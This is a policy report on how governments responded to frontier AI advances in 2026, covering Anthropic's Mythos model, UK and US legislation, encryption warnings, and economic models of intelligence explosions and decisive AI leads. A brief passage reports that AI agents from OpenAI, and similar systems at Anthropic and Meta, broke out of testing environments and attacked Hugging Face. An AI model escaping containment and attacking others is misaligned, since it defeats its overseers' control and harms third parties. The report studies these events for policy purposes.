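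Some European governments were already moving away from American suppliers. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it was replacing the American data company Palantir with a French one, and its German counterpart made a similar change. These decisions were about data analysis and probably had other causes, so they are weak evidence of a reaction to the suspension. Replacing a frontier model would be much harder. The German Marshall Fund paper argues that full independence is probably not achievable, and expects Europe to use its own systems for national security data and American ones for most other things. The main alternative to American models may be Chinese ones. The paper says these could reportedly do most of what Fable 5 did, but were not close to Mythos 5.

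### Accords and bills after the summer's incidents

In July, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision, broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents with their own systems, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Governments had worried mainly about people misusing AI, but now they also had to consider attacks that nobody had ordered.

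Most governments responded with questions and plans. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, the head of a committee asked ministers whether voluntary promises by AI companies were still enough. The European Commission issued an action plan on AI and cyber security in July. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, gathered senior officials to prepare a speech on the EU's priorities for 2027, and AI took up most of the agenda. Satariano and Kang report in *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind* that her new AI adviser talked about economic gains while others at the meeting raised the dangers.

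Britain was losing some of its early warning at about this time. Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1, its next model, to AISI for testing before release, so AISI could not repeat its six-day evaluation on the new model. Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister over the summer, faced questions about this in the House of Commons and acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Mondaq mentions fears that the United States wanted to keep new models under its own control.

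The American government relied on voluntary arrangements. On 25 September, after President Trump met China's leader Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, according to Axios. Four days later, Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce the accord. In early October the administration set up a high-level task force on *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the technology could bring enormous benefits and serious risks (IANS, *US forms high-level task force to regulate AI superintelligence*, 2026).

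Some legislators wanted to go much further. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in Britain and the United States. The British bill, from the Labour member of parliament Alex Sobel, defines superintelligence by its effects, as an AI system that could seriously damage Britain's security. It would let the government monitor and restrict steps toward building one. The definition avoids an argument about how intelligent a machine is, but it might cover a good hacking model that is not superintelligent in the usual sense. The Commons was due to debate the bill on 13 November. The government did not support it, and bills from individual members rarely become law without that support.

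In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban. Their bill would also create a federal AI department and make companies suspend advanced work until the department had set safety rules. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, Sanders plans to revive the bill in January, because bills lapse when a new Congress begins.

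In November the Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress, and more than half of voters in one exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cross-party group of more than two dozen House members then formed a caucus to draft AI bills and respond quickly to incidents. The most developed proposal, the FRONTIER Act, was still changing. Lori Trahan, its Democratic author, wanted audits of companies that use AI to build better AI, but her Republican co-author had not yet agreed. Some future committee chairs also opposed creating a special AI panel in the House because it would take work away from them.

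### Burnham's warning and the encryption notice

On 29 November the directors of AISI wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham released the letter the next day and explained it to a parliamentary committee. AISI believed, but was not certain, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham was most worried about AI that builds better AI with little or no human involvement, a prospect he said "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to WSOC-TV (2026).

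Burnham also pointed to a cyberattack the week before. Someone had broken into the systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and the government had taken some services offline. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools, though investigators had not established who was behind it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). Part of that rise could come from people looking for AI in attacks they would once have reported differently.

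The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the government's measures. Burnham would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier models, for defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A National Cyber Action Plan, which Kendall and Jarvis had promised "shortly" on 15 April, would follow 238 days later, on 9 December.

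Burnham's largest proposal was a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he wants members of the G20, a group of large economies that Britain leads in 2027, to sign. Companies would have to be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts would check them, and people would keep the ability to step in when a system goes wrong. The leaders' summit in Manchester is on 27 and 28 November 2027, almost a year after his speech. If AISI's four-month doubling time continued, models' cyber capabilities would grow about eightfold over that year. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AISI is to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, which could let some countries start sooner.

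The lack of American support may be a bigger obstacle than the date. The G20 works by consensus, most of the leading AI companies are American, and Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. His government gives its AI testing centre about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. On the day Burnham spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for American legislation that would let the government block unsafe models (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). Such a law would do more than a G20 text without American support.

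Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA and two other agencies announced in a joint statement that AI companies had told the American government about discoveries that weakened some of the encryption in current use. The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). The same day, the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to *post-quantum* encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

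Many people found it hard to reconcile the two messages. The joint statement did not name the affected systems or give any deadlines (The Paypers, *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, 2026). Experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still switch to the newer methods quickly (Geller, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026). This advice is consistent because upgrading is slow and expensive, so an organization that waits for proof of a break will start years too late.

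It is already too late to protect some information. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they can break the encryption, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Better encryption will protect messages sent after the upgrade, but not copies that a foreign intelligence service has already stored.

### What was fast and what was slow

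Governments were quickest to talk and to use powers they already had. Meetings and letters took up to 27 days. The American directive took effect within hours, and the White House could negotiate an accord without Congress. Trump had also signed an executive order in June to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption, months before the companies' discoveries became public.

Binding law took far longer, and nearly all the AI law that anyone could use in 2026 dated from before Mythos.

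| Law | Start | Result | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Bill introduced 7 January 2025 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 265 |
| British Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Bill introduced 12 November 2025 | Not yet law on 30 November 2026 | more than 383 |
| EU AI Act | Proposal 21 April 2021 | In force 1 August 2024 | 1,198 |

In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027, and for some products until August 2028, because companies and standards bodies were not ready. These duties have little to do with AI models that can hack, but the delay shows how long implementation can take after a parliament has voted.

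Britain has no general AI law. The Labour government promised one under Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer. Mondaq expects the next chance to announce a bill to come in late 2027 at the earliest, because the current session of parliament began only in May 2026, but the government could introduce one sooner. Some of the delay comes from disagreement about what to do, since ministers rejected a legal power to switch off a dangerous model in an emergency.

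It is less clear that slow legislation did much harm in these months. The cyber bill would make hospitals, energy companies and others report serious attacks within 24 hours, with larger fines for poor security. But it does not cover government services, including the department that attackers broke into in November. On 30 November ministers offered only to add a commitment to review that exclusion. Passing the bill in May probably would not have stopped that attack. After the attack, Burnham ordered a rapid review of every department's defences, which he could have done in April without consulting anyone.

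No government outside the United States built a rival to Mythos, and none could have done so in eight months by buying chips and hiring staff from scratch. The EU put more money into technology in its long-term budget, and Britain's £500 million paid for testing and protection, but neither measure will soon give a country its own frontier model.

### A shift in power or a cybersecurity scare

In several ways, the spring of 2026 looks like a rapid shift in power. On 7 April a US company had a tool that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Within weeks the main US electronic spying agency was using it, while the White House kept it from allied governments that asked for it. In June Washington showed that it could cut off worldwide access to a model in an evening, and such control over software that others depend on is a real gain in power.

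But the lead over other American companies lasted only weeks. A week after the announcement, OpenAI expanded its own program giving security professionals access to hacking models, and Farrell described its GPT-5.4-Cyber as similarly capable to Mythos. By May, AISI had reported that GPT-5.5 also beat the earlier trend. Some unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos soon after its limited launch. China's position is harder to judge because the claim that its models were close to Fable 5 rests on unnamed reports. But even a gap of many months would not be the growing lead that the next section examines.

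The tool also helped defenders. Once Mozilla repaired a flaw in Firefox, attackers could no longer use it in Europe or America, so allies could receive some of the protection without having the model. Nobody shared the benefits of the American atomic bomb in that way in 1945. Allies would still have been better off with the model, because nobody else was going to check a German bank's private software.

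Governments mostly treated the advances as a security problem and told companies to install updates. European finance ministers and central bankers led the discussion in May, and they wanted access to an American product so that banks could test their systems. None of these reactions was balancing against the United States in the usual sense, and Europe's interest in its own technology predated Mythos. Washington did not put protecting its lead over China above everything else. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of the main type.

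The episode was therefore mainly a cybersecurity scare, though midway through it the United States also demonstrated its power over its allies. That makes it a fairly easy test of how quickly democracies can respond. Attackers apparently took until November to do serious harm to a British ministry using AI, so Britain had more than seven months to strengthen its departments, but it did not use that time well.

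The test was also easy because the company with the capability announced it and gave it to a friendly government to examine. AISI's six days are impressive, but they measure only how fast Britain can recognize an advance that someone shows it. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 removed that access for one model. A Chinese company working for its own government would never have offered access, and British officials would have had to learn about the model from spies, chip counts, or its effects on their own networks.

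## How quickly an AI lead could become too large to answer

Anthropic's lead over other American companies in the spring of 2026 lasted only weeks, so it did not show how long governments would have to respond to a lead that kept growing. No country has yet had such a lead, so estimates of the response time come from economic models and thought experiments. Some imply that a government would have only a few months and others ten years or more, partly because they concern different kinds of lead.

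### Progress, lag and power

People often confuse how fast AI improves, how many months the follower is behind, and how much power that gap gives the leader.

AI has been improving faster. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and about every four months from 2024 on. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one capability index. The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards.

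The follower has been fairly close behind the leader. At the start of 2026 Epoch estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Open models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best closed ones. These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. Companies may use better models internally for months, and Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, so the real lag may be longer.

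If two countries' AI capabilities grow at the same steady percentage rate, a constant lag in months means a constant ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's. When growth speeds up, that ratio rises even if the lag in months stays the same.

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage when the follower is seven months behind |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5-fold |
| 7 months | 2-fold |
| 4 months | 3.4-fold |
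| 2 months | 11-fold |
| 1 month | 128-fold |

The gap in capability that a seven-month lag represents has already grown on a small scale, from less than 5 points on Epoch's index at the rate of progress before April 2024 to almost 9 at the later rate. A government that tracked only the lag in months would have seen no change.

It is much harder to say how much power such a gap confers. It might make no military difference, or it might let the leader do one important thing that the follower can't, such as breaking into a well-defended network. Most attempts to quantify the advantage focus on income instead, because economists have ways to model it.

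### How an intelligence explosion would work

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops that could speed up AI progress. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or help build more chips. The software loop could run fastest because it doesn't require new factories.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines the software loop alone, holding the number of chips fixed. It starts from the point at which AI can do all the work of the researchers at a leading AI company. The company could then run many more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, perhaps several orders of magnitude more. The automated researchers would improve the software, which would make them better or cheaper to run, and the cycle would repeat.

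Whether this accelerates depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Suppose each doubling of the total research effort so far doubles the quality of the software $r$ times. In a simple version of the model, each doubling of software quality then takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If $r$ is 2, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the last, and a doubling time of six months falls to three months after two doublings and to six weeks after four. If $r$ is one half, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress keeps slowing.

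To estimate whether $r$ is above or below 1 for AI, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. For language models, one study found that the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. An informal estimate found that the cost of running a model halved every 3.6 months. They used six months for both and concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which puts $r$ above 1.

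That conclusion relies on past trends continuing after AI replaces the researchers. The pace of improvement also varies a lot by field. Image recognition took 15 or 16 months per doubling, while in a broad study of algorithms, nearly half the types had barely improved over several decades.

AI progress has two obvious bottlenecks, chips and training time. Researchers need chips to run experiments, so a thousand times as many researchers with the same chips would not make progress a thousand times as fast. Training a new model can also take months. Eth and Davidson accept that both would slow progress, but think better algorithms could keep reducing the computing power and time needed for experiments and training runs. If so, the first system to fully automate AI research might lead to dramatically better ones within months.

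A follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimates about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. These estimates depend partly on how far software could improve before reaching physical limits. One author has since agreed with a critic that this is much more uncertain than the simulations allow for, and that the more dramatic outcomes should have been given more weight.

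The leader in such an explosion might not stay ahead permanently. If its software approached its limits after a year, a follower that had started its own explosion seven months after the leader could catch up soon afterwards. The danger is that the leader would use those months to do something the follower could not undo. The follower might also be slow to notice, because a software explosion needs no new data centres that satellites could photograph. Eth and Davidson point out that most proposals for regulating AI rely on tracking computing hardware, and that governments would instead have to monitor companies' internal work.

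### Decisions at the old speed

Parliaments don't act faster just because technology advances faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They reason that total AI thinking is growing more than 500 times as fast as total human thinking, so once the two are of similar size, total research effort would grow far faster than it does now.

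They illustrate the result by imagining that the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to choose his reply to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

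The same conversion applies to the cases in earlier sections. Germany took 103 days to approve its special fund for the armed forces. At ten times today's pace, as much technological change would happen in those 103 days as now happens in almost three years. The law also requires some delays. The American drug regulator has to give 15 days' notice of its advisory meetings, and its meeting on the first Covid vaccine came almost a month after the trial results.

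AI advisers might help governments decide faster, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the speed of human thinking and institutional schedules to remain the limit. They also argue that some preparations, such as agreements to share power or reforms of slow institutions, are feasible only before an intelligence explosion starts.

Officials' beliefs about how much time they have to respond may change how they decide. RAND, an American research organisation, ran exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that their advice depended on how much time they thought was left. Those who expected a large advantage from moving first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Officials who believe they have little time could therefore decide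 faster, even if that belief is wrong, and skip checks that might have exposed the mistake.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country that leads in AI might become dominant without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson describes how in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), a post he calls speculative and tentative.

When all economies grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Davidson thinks that this would change once AI and robots could do all human work. A country could then turn its output into more labour, and that labour would produce more output. Growth would become faster as the economy became larger, so the largest economy would also grow fastest. In the equation he uses, an economy that starts at size $Y_0$ reaches

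$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

after time $t$, where $k$ is a constant. The formula eventually gives an infinite economy, so it can only describe a limited period.

Suppose the leader starts with 60 percent of world output and the rest of the world, trading as one bloc, has 40 percent, so the leader is 1.5 times as large. Halfway to the date at which the formula breaks down, it is only twice as large. After 90 percent of the time it is 6 times as large, and after 99 percent it is 51 times as large. For most of the period, a rival that watched only the ratio between the two economies would see little cause for alarm.

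Davidson then considers what could prevent this:

- Countries that trade grow together, so a leader with less than half of world output could lose to a bloc of everyone else. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks that it could plausibly pass half, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold in the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.
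- No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, so a leader that cut off trade might lose two-thirds of its output for a time. Davidson thinks it might accept this if its economy would soon be doubling every year or faster.
- Followers can copy. They can buy a robot and take it apart, train their models on the answers of the leader's models, or steal designs.

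Davidson thinks the most convincing objection to the idea that a leading country could outgrow the world is that other countries would copy its technology. He concludes that the leader could probably still do it, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. By default the technology would spread, because American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. In his example, American AI systems would tell German workers how to build better robots in German factories, so Germany would end up with the robots.

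A government that wanted to prevent this would have to ban many profitable sales and make its own country poorer in the short run. Davidson can imagine that happening if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government, or if the United States and its allies tried to outgrow authoritarian countries, as they have begun to do with export controls on chips.

The difference matters a great deal to Germany, Japan or Britain, which would be inside the bloc in the second case and possibly outside it in the first. The need for effort also makes the shift easier to notice, because other countries would see a leader stop selling to them, whereas it can improve its software in secret.

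### RAND's model of economic dominance

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks when a temporary lead would start to reinforce itself. He defines a "decisive economic advantage" as a situation in which the gap keeps widening and the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. The term does not cover whether the leader could coerce anyone, so it is narrower than "decisive strategic advantage".

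His model has a leader and a follower and tracks the gaps between them in three things: the quality of their AI ($x$), how widely they use it ($z$), and how much computing hardware they have ($h$). In some versions it also tracks a gap in ordinary capital. The gaps in quality and use, amplified by capital, determine the gap in income per person. The leader starts with a head start that lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. After that, if hardware is plentiful, the gaps change as follows:

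$$\Delta\dot{x} = \lambda_x\,\Delta x + \beta\,\Delta z$$

$$\Delta\dot{z} = \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\,\Delta z$$

The left sides are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use change. The two $\lambda$ terms describe how each gap would change by itself. A negative $\lambda$ means the gap would shrink, for instance because the follower copies the leader. A positive $\lambda_x$ means that better AI speeds up AI research, which is an intelligence explosion. $\beta$ measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, and $\rho$ measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use.

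If both $\lambda$ terms are negative, the gaps still grow whenever

$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z.$$

The left side measures the strength of the loop in which use improves quality and quality increases use, and the right side measures the strength of the forces that close the gaps. Suppose both $\lambda$ terms are −0.2, so each gap alone would halve in about three and a half years and the right side is 0.04. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the lead fades, but if both are 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and the lead grows even without an intelligence explosion.

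Scarce hardware changes the condition, because a country can't use more AI than its chips can run. The loop then has to go through income: the leader earns more, buys more chips, uses more AI and learns from it. This loop is usually weaker. In Sytsma's "stable gap" example, the lead would keep growing if hardware were plentiful. With scarce hardware, it lasts through the 20 years he simulates but stays limited. Scarcity doesn't always help the follower, though. If the leader reinvests enough of its income, it can build a stock of chips that the follower can't afford to match.

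### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run, with random values for most of the terms. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs. In 39 to 62 percent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader became at least a hundred times richer than the follower. At that point, a tenth of the leader's annual income, if spent on hardware, would equal what the follower earned in ten years.

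About 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap included an intelligence explosion. Even these runs took about ten years on average to reach it. In a shorter essay on the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma writes that some took only three years and that the runs without an explosion typically took about 14.5. All of these times start from a world where AI can already replace human workers completely.

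The percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had an intelligence explosion by assumption. He based the upper limit on Eth and Davidson's work, using a fourfold speed-up of software progress and assuming that a quarter of the gain would remain as a lasting gap after the follower had copied what it could. If only a tenth remained, the limit would be about 0.2. He used the whole range from 0 to 1 for $\beta$ and $\rho$ because no data exist. Their product averages 0.25, whereas the forces that close the gaps cannot exceed about 0.11 when both are working. Most combinations were therefore bound to diverge when hardware was plentiful.

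Sytsma says the results are not forecasts. They show that a self-reinforcing lead is possible under many assumptions, but the share of runs that produce one is not a probability. The model also leaves out alliances and the responses of institutions, which are the main subject of this report. Its follower doesn't respond to the growing gap unless Sytsma adds a policy.

### Acting early or acting strongly

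Sytsma tested two kinds of policy, each starting when the leader had become five times richer. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and its supply of hardware, for example by tightly controlling chips and the machines that make them. "Ecosystem containment" limits the leader's sales in other countries through standards, certification and procurement rules.

| Policy, starting at a fivefold gap | Hundredfold gap avoided, runs with an intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gap avoided, other runs |
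|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial did not prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years in runs with an explosion and 6.9 years in runs without one.

The contrast between the two columns partly results from how the model was set up. Strong denial lowers $\lambda_x$ by only 0.06, and $\lambda_x$ could be as high as 0.5 in the explosion runs, so the policy could turn it negative only where the explosion was already weak. A policy that stopped the leader's research would do better, but the model provides no evidence on whether one exists. The right-hand column is also based on only about 80 runs.

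The report's curves only partly support the claim in Sytsma's essay that earlier, weaker action consistently worked better than later, stronger action. In runs with an explosion, strong denial worked about 25 percent of the time if it started early, roughly double the 11.5 percent if it started at the fivefold gap. Weak denial worked only 3 percent of the time at that gap. If starting early also doubled its success rate, it would reach about 6 percent, still well below the rate for strong denial that started late. Medium denial that started early would do about as well as strong denial that started late. In runs without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well across the early starting points and still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time at the fivefold gap, so earlier, weaker action could do only slightly better.

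The curves show that a policy of a given strength usually works better the sooner it starts, and that delay weakens its effect most during an intelligence explosion. That is a good reason for a government to shorten the response lag, but not to settle for a weak measure because it is quick.

Denial also requires the follower to control something the leader needs. Most middle powers have little influence of this kind, but the Netherlands and Japan make machines that advanced chip plants depend on. This gives them influence at least until the leader learns to do without those machines.

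### Windows and lead times

For many responses, the implementation lag alone lasts years. The table shows construction times that Sytsma collected for computing hardware, along with timelines for an arms treaty and a submarine program.

| Response | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Data centre | 1.25 to 5.5 years |
| Chip plant | 2.5 to 6.5 years |
| New START nuclear arms treaty, from the opening of talks in 2009 to entry into force in 2011 | almost 2 years |
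| Nuclear-powered submarines for Australia, from the announcement in 2021 to the first planned delivery | about 11 years |

Some efforts go faster. The American company xAI said it got its first large computing centre in Memphis running in 122 days in 2024, using an existing factory building. The 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests took effect 87 days after the final talks opened. But xAI could buy the chips, and a follower might not be able to. The 1963 talks also came after almost five years of failed ones. The Australian date also depends on American shipyards having a submarine to spare.

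A software intelligence explosion could produce several years of AI progress in less than a year. A government could not begin and finish any of the responses in the table in that time, so it would have to rely on what it already had, as Britain did in the summer of 1940.

RAND's typical ten years to a hundredfold gap seem to leave much more time, but a response that took all ten years would come far too late. If the logarithm of the income gap grows at a continuous rate of 30 percent a year, the leader would be five times richer about three and a half years before it was a hundred times richer. In a ten-year run, the gap would therefore reach fivefold after about six and a half years. Germany took almost 37 months after the invasion of Ukraine to settle how to pay for its rearmament. A country that took as long to fund a chip plant would have it working five and a half to nine and a half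 years after recognizing the problem. It would meet the fivefold deadline only if it recognized the shift almost at once and construction went well.

In the fastest runs, the gap reaches a hundredfold in three years. Only a data centre or a treaty could be completed in time, and either would need a quick decision.

### The case for a longer window

Sceptics can point out that large technological leads have eroded before. Britain lost its lead in machinery although it tried to stop the technology from spreading, and the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to match leading American ones at a fraction of the cost, despite American export controls. According to Forethought's post, OpenAI had made such models easier to reproduce just by announcing its own and publishing a graph of how performance rose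 with computing power.

Sytsma's model may understate how fast followers can catch up. In the model, a follower closes the gap at a fixed percentage rate, but a country that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to try. Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap could end up very large but finite instead of growing forever. He responds to the DeepSeek example by arguing that matching the leader's AI is not enough, because a follower with equally good AI but a tenth of the chips can use it for only a tenth as much work.

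Physical production would probably slow a leader as well. Davidson estimated in his post that soon after AI could do all human work, the stock of factories, machines and other physical capital would take about a year to double. He put the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. If its capital doubled every year, a company that started with $1 trillion would need almost nine years to match that, assuming the rest of the world's stock stayed the same. He later added that the doubling could be faster after a software intelligence explosion. Even so, the leader would have to build mines, power plants and factories before its software made it much richer, and other countries could see them being built.

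If Fearon is right that AI would not make a disarming strike reliable, nuclear weapons would protect some followers however rich the leader became. South Korea's economy is about 60 times as large as North Korea's, yet South Korea can't dominate the North, which has nuclear weapons and a powerful neighbour in China. Germany and Japan would have less protection because they have no nuclear weapons of their own. If the United States were the leader, they would rely for their defence on the country whose growing power they needed to offset.

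In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that if countries race all-out to AGI because they believe the first to reach it would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, the race itself would endanger the United States. They draw on the Cold War nuclear rivalry to propose deterring conflict over AI by making the AI ecosystem more resilient.

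Armed forces also tend to adopt new technology slowly. Britain first used tanks in 1916, but 24 years passed before Germany used them to win a campaign in six weeks. An army with much better AI would still need to develop a doctrine for using it, and a rival could catch up in the meantime.

Cyber attacks are the main exception, because they need hardly any new equipment. A country might therefore have ten years before a rival's economy became too large to match, but only months to protect its networks.

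## Ways to respond sooner or to gain time

A democracy that expects to respond too late can try to shorten its recognition, decision and implementation lags. It can also try to lengthen the response window, either by slowing down the leader in AI or by making its lead less dangerous. Responding faster usually means debating less and acting on weaker evidence, and slowing the leader down may mean threatening a nuclear-armed state.

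### Monitoring and triggers

Continuous monitoring of frontier AI helps governments recognize a shift in power sooner. But a rival government would not hand over its models for testing, so most of the evidence about them would have to come from spies and satellites. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects intelligence on AI to become more important than intelligence on rival armed forces.

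It is not obvious what the agencies should watch. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to AI progress by themselves, because better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1, for example, surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations.

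Governments can decide in advance how to respond to evidence by agreeing on a *trigger*, which commits them to a fixed step when a measurement passes a fixed level, like the automatic rules that Friedman preferred for recessions. For example, a parliament could legislate that if a foreign model can break into well-defended networks unaided, ministers must report to parliament within a week and the network defence agency receives extra money. This would shorten the recognition lag, because nobody would have to argue about whether the result mattered, and would remove most of the decision lag.

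Because AI improves continuously, it is hard to choose the level that should trigger a response. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a leader could add computing power in steps too small to alarm its rival. A leader that knew the trigger could also hide its best model.

False alarms are the other problem, and they can outnumber real ones even when the monitoring is good. Suppose a decisive shift begins in one year out of 50, and the monitors catch nine out of ten shifts but raise a false alarm in one quiet year out of ten. Over 500 years, the 10 shifts would produce 9 alarms and the 490 quiet years would produce 49. Only 9 of the 58 alarms, about 16 percent, would be real.

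On these numbers, a step is worth taking automatically if the harm it would prevent is more than about six and a half times its cost. Repairing software or calling parliament back would probably meet that threshold, but attacking another country's data centres would not, because a mistake could start a war. Triggers are therefore best suited to steps that a government can reverse.

### Powers and money granted in advance

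Parliament can also shorten the decision lag by delegating authority before a crisis. In *The 30-Day problem*, Enow suggests that elected representatives set broad limits and let standing expert bodies make quick technical decisions within them, subject to audit and review. She also proposes temporary rules that governments could test before making them permanent. Enow is a public policy student, and her short essay does not measure how much time either idea would save.

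Britain already has a general law of this kind, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations without a prior vote. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. The act would suit the first days of a large cyberattack, but it does not fit a rival's growing lead in AI. It requires an event or situation that threatens serious damage, and a foreign country's progress in AI research might not qualify until it was too late to catch up.

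Expiry dates protect democratic control only if someone other than the government has to renew the powers. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it, so presidents have been able to extend the emergency declared over Iran in November 1979 for more than four decades. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, as Trump did twice in 2019. The British rule is stronger because the powers end if Parliament does nothing.

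Later review has a similar weakness, because Parliament can repeal a regulation but cannot undo an act of sabotage or return a secret to the company that lost it. Reviewers also need to know the reasons for a decision, and the American directive of June 2026 on Anthropic's models did not give its reasons in detail. Requiring the government to publish them within a few days would have caused almost no delay.

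Money is easier to delegate safely. Congress pays into a disaster relief fund before anyone knows where the next hurricane will strike, and a legislature could set up a similar fund for AI, with a spending limit and a list of permitted uses. But like Britain's emergency powers in 1940, the money would do little for a country that first had to build a chip plant.

### Faster buying and AI advisers

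In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its organizations to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. According to Enow, the strategy also includes a "Joint Acceleration Reserve" to move resources faster, while Congress keeps its oversight. If the armed forces meet the deadline, they will avoid much of the implementation lag of ordinary procurement, which can take years.

The order applies only to models that companies release to the public, so it would not have covered Mythos Preview. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organization, said in an interview with Rodriguez that armed forces also need time to test a model and adapt their doctrine to it. A middle power that deploys American models quickly also becomes dependent on them sooner.

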